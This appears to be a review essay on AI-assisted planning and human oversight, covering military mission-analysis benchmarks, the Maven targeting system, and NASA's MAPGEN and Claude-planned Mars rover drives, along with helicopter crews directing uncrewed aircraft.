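MA-Bench has no human baseline. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team would need a week or more to write each brief, so they spent the experts' time on the requirements instead. It is therefore unclear whether 62% is better or worse than a real staff would manage. A list that experts compile without time pressure probably contains points that any one staff would miss. Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which supplies planning software to the US military, but they have released the documents, briefs and grades for others to check. The test also leaves out newer models, including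 Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

In a small experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, described in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Weist and Kepley (2026) compared 14 students working mostly by hand with two students who set up AI agents for the same task. The larger group took about five hours and the pair took two, or roughly 70 person-hours against 4. Weist and Kepley rated the pair's brief 60% equivalent to the larger group's. Excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw, they rated it 90% equivalent.

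On this scale, 100% meant an exact match with the staff's brief, so the agents could never score higher than the staff, even though Weist and Kepley thought the agents' mission statement was clearer. The comparison used only one brief from the staff and one from the agents. The most useful finding may be that the agents' brief lacked elements such as risk assessments because the people who set up the agents left gaps in their instructions. The college has also tried language models in the wargaming step, as *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes.

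### Planning tools in service in 2026

Armed forces publish little about the tools they use, and Park and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature such systems are. The best-documented tool is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to give it long-term funding, and that every regional command already used it.

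CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven splits the work between software and people. Software marks possible targets in drone and satellite images, and analysts check the labels. The user selects a target, and Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with figures such as distance, fuel and time. The user then picks one and orders the strike. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can also set constraints first by asking for lists of certain types of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance.

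Maven lets fewer people do more. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a cell of about 20 people performed as well as a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 people. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets in advance.

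CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour, but after an accidental strike on a girls' school in Iran, Defense One (2026) argued that targeting had become too fast for people to validate. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and was fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. US military intelligence apparently missed the change.

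The targeting of the school is a real case of a plan that started from a false fact. It doesn't show that speed caused the error, because reviewers who relied on the same outdated record would have approved the target however long they took. Speed would matter if it left them no time to look for a newer source. Neither CSIS nor Defense One gives an error rate for targeting with or without Maven, so their disagreement remains unresolved.

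The language model inside Maven is also changing. It had been Anthropic's Claude, but in 2026 the Pentagon told its contractors to remove Claude after a dispute over the terms of use. Anthropic challenged the order in court. The military would need to repeat any error-rate measurements it made with Claude on the replacement model.

With newer tools, software does more of the drafting. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and offers commanders targeting options "within seconds". It doesn't select or strike targets itself, according to the announcement quoted in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told the publication that tracking how every AI agent performs is a major challenge.

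Thunderforge, another Pentagon programme, uses AI agents for planning and simulation at the commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that planning teams with such tools completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with equal or better quality. The figure appears in Scale AI's promotional material, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, and the summary attributes the test to a research organisation it doesn't name. The claim is about people working with the software, so it is more relevant to a real staff than the software's speed alone. Even if the software drafts in seconds, a team that finishes 36% sooner still needs nearly two thirds of the original time.

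## Planning for Mars rovers and uncrewed aircraft

The people who plan a Mars rover's day have hours to check their work but almost no chance to correct it afterwards. *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) reports that a radio signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to reach the rover and return, so nobody can steer it by joystick. Staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) send at least a day's commands at once, which moves the whole plan from the proposed part to the executed part. A crew directing uncrewed aircraft can still change its orders in flight but has little time to think about them.

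### How MAPGEN filled a rover's day

NASA landed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity on Mars in January 2004. At first, the team on Earth had 19.5 hours to study each day's data, agree on the next day's work and prepare the commands. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues built software for one part of this job, turning the scientists' requests into a timed plan, and describe it in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. Earlier spacecraft teams had mostly planned by hand, using software that could simulate a plan and identify broken flight rules (the rules for operating a spacecraft safely) but couldn't help repair the plan.

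Scientists deliberately requested more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its time or energy would go to waste. The requests waited in a "hopper" until an operator, whose official title was Tactical Activity Planner, moved them into the plan. There were three ways to do this:

| Command | What the operator chooses | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | nothing | which requests to include, and when |
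| Plan selected goals | a few requests | where they fit among the activities already in the plan |
| Place selected goals | one request and a rough time for it | the nearest time that breaks no rule |

The software also added whatever the requested activities depended on, such as warming up equipment. To avoid keeping the operator waiting, it limited the effort it spent on each request, with a higher limit for more important ones. When it reached the limit, it left the request out, so a rejected request might still have fitted in the plan.

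### Moving one activity without breaking the rest

MAPGEN stored a range of possible start times for each activity and displayed one choice from each range. Suppose an arm measurement takes an hour and a drive takes 90 minutes. Both must happen between 10:00 and 15:00, and a flight rule forbids moving the arm while driving. Either could go first, so the software picks an order, say the measurement and then the drive. That leaves two conditions:

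measurement start + 60 minutes ≤ drive start

drive start + 90 minutes ≤ 15:00

The measurement can therefore start between 10:00 and 12:30, and the drive between 11:00 and 13:30. The screen shows them at 10:00 and 11:00.

If the operator drags the measurement to 11:30, the drive can't start before 12:30, so the software moves the drive from 11:00 to 12:30, the closest permitted time. The operator can't drag the measurement past 12:30, because the drive would finish too late. Bresina and colleagues call this kind of move a "constrained move". To put the measurement after the drive, the operator needs a "super-move", which suspends the software's choice of order until the move is finished. The drive can then stay at 11:00 and the measurement can go to 13:00.

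Once the software has fixed the order, it can calculate these ranges in polynomial time. Choosing the order is harder and requires a search.

After every change, MAPGEN searched for a plan close to the previous one. It recorded each activity's last scheduled time in a reference schedule and favoured times near those. The reference schedule didn't have to be a valid plan, so an operator could also set rough times for activities in the hopper and have the software turn them into a plan that obeyed the rules.

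The closest plan isn't always the best one, though. If the operator in the example drags the measurement back to 10:00, the same rule leaves the drive at 12:30, and the rover is idle for an hour and a half. Barrett and colleagues report that one of the main things operators did in MAPGEN was slide activities earlier to fill gaps.

### Why operators rarely planned everything at once

The "plan all" command fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used it. They had to present the plan at a meeting where scientists and engineers criticised it, and Bresina and colleagues found that a plan made entirely by software was too hard to analyse in the time available. These plans had no structure that made sense to a person, and they often did not reflect preferences that nobody had put into the model.

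Operators preferred to add a few requests at a time with "plan selected goals". This produced a similar plan to "plan all", but they understood the plan as it grew and had a complete one ready at almost any moment. Grover and colleagues' description of MAPGEN as a system in which the software leads therefore fits "plan all", which operators avoided, better than "plan selected goals".

This somewhat supports the argument that drafting keeps a person's attention on the plan, but the operators didn't draft every step. They chose what went into the plan and when to stop and look at it, while the software fitted the activities together. Users of CADET, the Army's planning tool, had a similar option but soon stopped using it because they trusted the results. The rover operators may have kept using theirs because they had to defend the plan in front of experts that same day. If so, a fire service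 that wants its commanders to read machine drafts could ask them to explain the plan to someone. Bresina and colleagues didn't count errors under either command, so it's unclear whether the operators who planned in small steps also caught more mistakes.

### What the builders wanted to fix

The clearest lesson for Bresina and colleagues was that MAPGEN needed better explanations, especially of why an activity wouldn't fit in the plan. MAPGEN could list a "nogood", a minimal set of constraints that can't all be satisfied at once. Operators found these lists useful when editing constraints. During plan building, however, a list could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used these lists, to find bugs.

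Part of the trouble came from choices the software had made earlier. Suppose it has put the arm measurement before the drive, and a scientist now requests a photograph that must come after the drive and before the measurement. The request conflicts with an order that no person chose or cares about. The operator can easily fix this once they know the cause, but in a real plan that choice would be hard to find in a long chain of others. Bresina and colleagues worked on summaries that typically shortened the lists by a factor of ten, but a list of 300 items would still have 30 left.

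Operators also lacked a good way to express preferences. A scientist could require three images of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but couldn't ask for them to be as far apart as possible. Operators couldn't protect part of a plan from changes, or ask what they would have to give up to allow a longer drive.

MAPGEN always kept its plan consistent, so operators couldn't work with a plan that broke a rule, even temporarily. The developers designed a way to switch rules off but never got to build it. This mattered because mission staff sometimes formally waived flight rules, as Barrett and colleagues report. They might waive a rule that didn't apply to the situation, or one that the rover, already in danger, would be safer breaking. RADAR's commander can reject a rule for a similar reason.

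### How much MAPGEN helped

Mission staff estimated that MAPGEN had increased the science from the two rovers by 20% to 40%, as SpaceNews reported during the mission. The figure came through Kanna Rajan, who led the MAPGEN project, and his team, with no explanation of how it was calculated. Both rovers used the software, so neither could serve as a comparison. The estimate also measures how much the rovers did, not how often their plans failed. If it's even roughly right, the $3.25 million development cost was small for such a gain.

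The reduction in planning time is better documented, but much of it came from a spreadsheet. At first, planning the activities for one Martian day took up to four hours. By 2009, planning as many as three Martian days often took less than 45 minutes. Barrett and colleagues credit an Excel template in which staff set out when the rover would be awake and how much energy it would use. The template became possible only after months of operations had shown staff what most days had in common. Given a good outline from Excel, staff mostly used MAPGEN to inspect the plan.

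People had thus taken back much of the work of writing the first draft, because a spreadsheet was quicker than a full planner for rough decisions. Once the plan was in MAPGEN, small changes were easy, but moving an observation to another day broke constraints that staff had already entered. Such moves were difficult and people rarely asked for them, though some might have improved the plan.

MAPGEN's output also needed much more work before it could be used. Staff added commands by hand for matters the software didn't model, and a simulation tested the combined commands for timing errors and broken flight rules. The team inspected and approved the schedule, then the individual command sequences and finally the combined set before sending anything. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that so much manual work gives people many opportunities to make errors, but also several to recover from them.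 They don't report how many errors each inspection caught, which another organisation would need to know to decide which inspections to copy.

### Leaving the timing to the rover

The Perseverance rover can adjust its own schedule. For more than two years after it landed in 2021, the team on Earth fixed the times of its activities in advance. Since 5 October 2023, software called On Board Planner has adjusted those times on board the rover (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). The software takes account of current conditions and how long each activity really took. If a task finishes half an hour early, for example, the rover can start the next one instead of waiting.

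The rover now spends much less time idle, and its scientific productivity has risen by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). The team in effect approves a set of possible schedules without knowing which one the rover will follow. It can no longer check just one schedule, because an activity that is safe at noon may not be safe at three o'clock.

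### Two drives with a route from a language model

Human drivers have planned rover routes for 28 years by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, at which the rover takes up new instructions. For two of Perseverance's drives, on 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's language model Claude marked them instead. NASA called these the first drives on another world planned by AI, but people and other software did part of the work:

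| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Supply data and experience from earlier drives | JPL engineers |
| Mark the waypoints and write the commands | Claude, using images from orbit and data on slopes |
| Criticise and revise the first draft | Claude |
| Review the route | JPL engineers, who also had images from the ground |
| Simulate the drive | JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover |
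| Steer between waypoints | the rover's AutoNav system |

The engineers made only minor changes to Claude's route, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Pictures from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than those from orbit, and the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

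This differs slightly from NASA's account, in which the AI planned the route without human input, using the same images and data that human planners use. If Anthropic's more detailed version is right, the reviewers found the problem because they had information that Claude lacked. A second language model with only the orbital images might well have approved the original route. The change may have been small, but sand can end a mission, and the Spirit rover never got out of the sand trap it drove into in 2009.

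The simulation checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands would work with the rover's software and to predict the rover's position and any hazards. That number measures how much of the rover the simulation tracked, not how many things could go wrong on the ground. Neither account reports that the simulation found the ripples.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, and NASA's map of the second drive shows the rover's tracks following the planned path very closely. The drives show that the arrangement can work, but two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 16% (the lower limit of the exact 95% interval). The rover also followed corrected routes with the help of AutoNav, which could steer around obstacles that the waypoints had missed, so the drives can't show how often Claude's own draft would have failed.

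The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports the estimate without measured times. A better test would have had human drivers draw their own routes over the same ground before seeing Claude's. This would also have shown whether drawing a route alerted them to the ripples, as it had alerted airline pilots to the risk from a moving storm.

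These appear to be the only such drives that NASA has announced. They make up about 1% of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had covered by 11 October 2026. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that people on Earth still choose the waypoints. The rover evaluates the terrain between them itself, and has done so for more than 90% of its total distance, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that drivers can replay a completed drive to see why the rover chose one path over another, which helps them plan the next drive.

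### Helping a helicopter crew direct uncrewed aircraft

Researchers at Bundeswehr University Munich have studied a crew that plans while flying. One person pilots a military helicopter, and another directs several uncrewed aircraft. *The MMP* (Strenzke and Schulte) describes the group's Mixed-initiative Mission Planner, which supports the person directing the uncrewed aircraft. The researchers decided against leaving all the planning to software because they feared that the crew would become complacent, fail to understand the plan and lose track of the situation.

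The planner works alongside an assistant system that evaluates the operator's plan. In *Modeling the Human Operator's Cognitive Process to Enable Assistant System Decisions* (2011), Strenzke and Schulte also want the assistant to recognise what the operator is currently doing. For example, if one aircraft has no task yet, a warning would only interrupt an operator who is still assigning tasks, but it would be useful to one who has moved on to watching a video feed and may have overlooked the aircraft. An assistant that examined only the plan couldn't distinguish these cases, because the plan has the same flaw in both.

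*Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) describes a later planning agent that fits new tasks into a crew's existing plan. When someone outside the crew asks to use one of its aircraft, the agent works out several ways to include the request, evaluates them and offers them to the crew. This is close to MAPGEN's "plan selected goals", except that the crew gets a choice of results. Roth and Schulte tested the agent in a helicopter simulator.

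The group has also run simulator trials with German military helicopter pilots, using an agent with three levels of automation that helps more or less as the situation requires. The advantages were clearest when pilots had a lot to do in little time, but that is also when they are least able to check a suggestion. A gain in speed or a lighter workload would therefore be weak evidence of reliability without a count of how often pilots accepted bad suggestions. The participants were the kind of people such a system is meant for, unlike the students who tested iPass.

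### Time to check and chances to recover

The rover teams and the helicopter crew face different limits on how they can deal with a bad step:

| Case | Time to check before a step goes out | What can happen after a bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit and Opportunity | part of a 19.5-hour cycle at first, and of a 10-hour one by 2009 | the rover can stop itself; new commands usually come a day or more later |
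| Perseverance's two AI-planned drives | enough for a review and a full simulation | the rover can steer around what it sees; people learn the result later |
| Uncrewed aircraft directed from a helicopter | whatever the flight allows | the crew can redirect the aircraft, but can't recover lost time or fuel |

Biesiadecki, a roboticist at JPL, explains that Spirit and Opportunity received commands at most about once a day. Even their simplest driving commands included automatic limits on tilt and motor current. Drivers also divided long drives into short stretches with a check after each one, and wrote in advance what the rover should do if it slipped. Commands to a rover can therefore include conditions for stopping, but a rover that stops with its wheels already buried may be unable to back out.

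Extra hours of review would not always prevent this, because images do not show what lies under the dust. A short drive followed by a check can reveal it while the rover can still turn back. In such cases, taking a small step early is safer than planning longer, provided the step can be reversed.

Crews in the air have less time to find errors that a careful review would catch. The rover teams' conditional commands suggest one way to help these crews. Before take-off, a crew could decide what each aircraft should do if it loses contact or meets an unexpected threat, and check those decisions.
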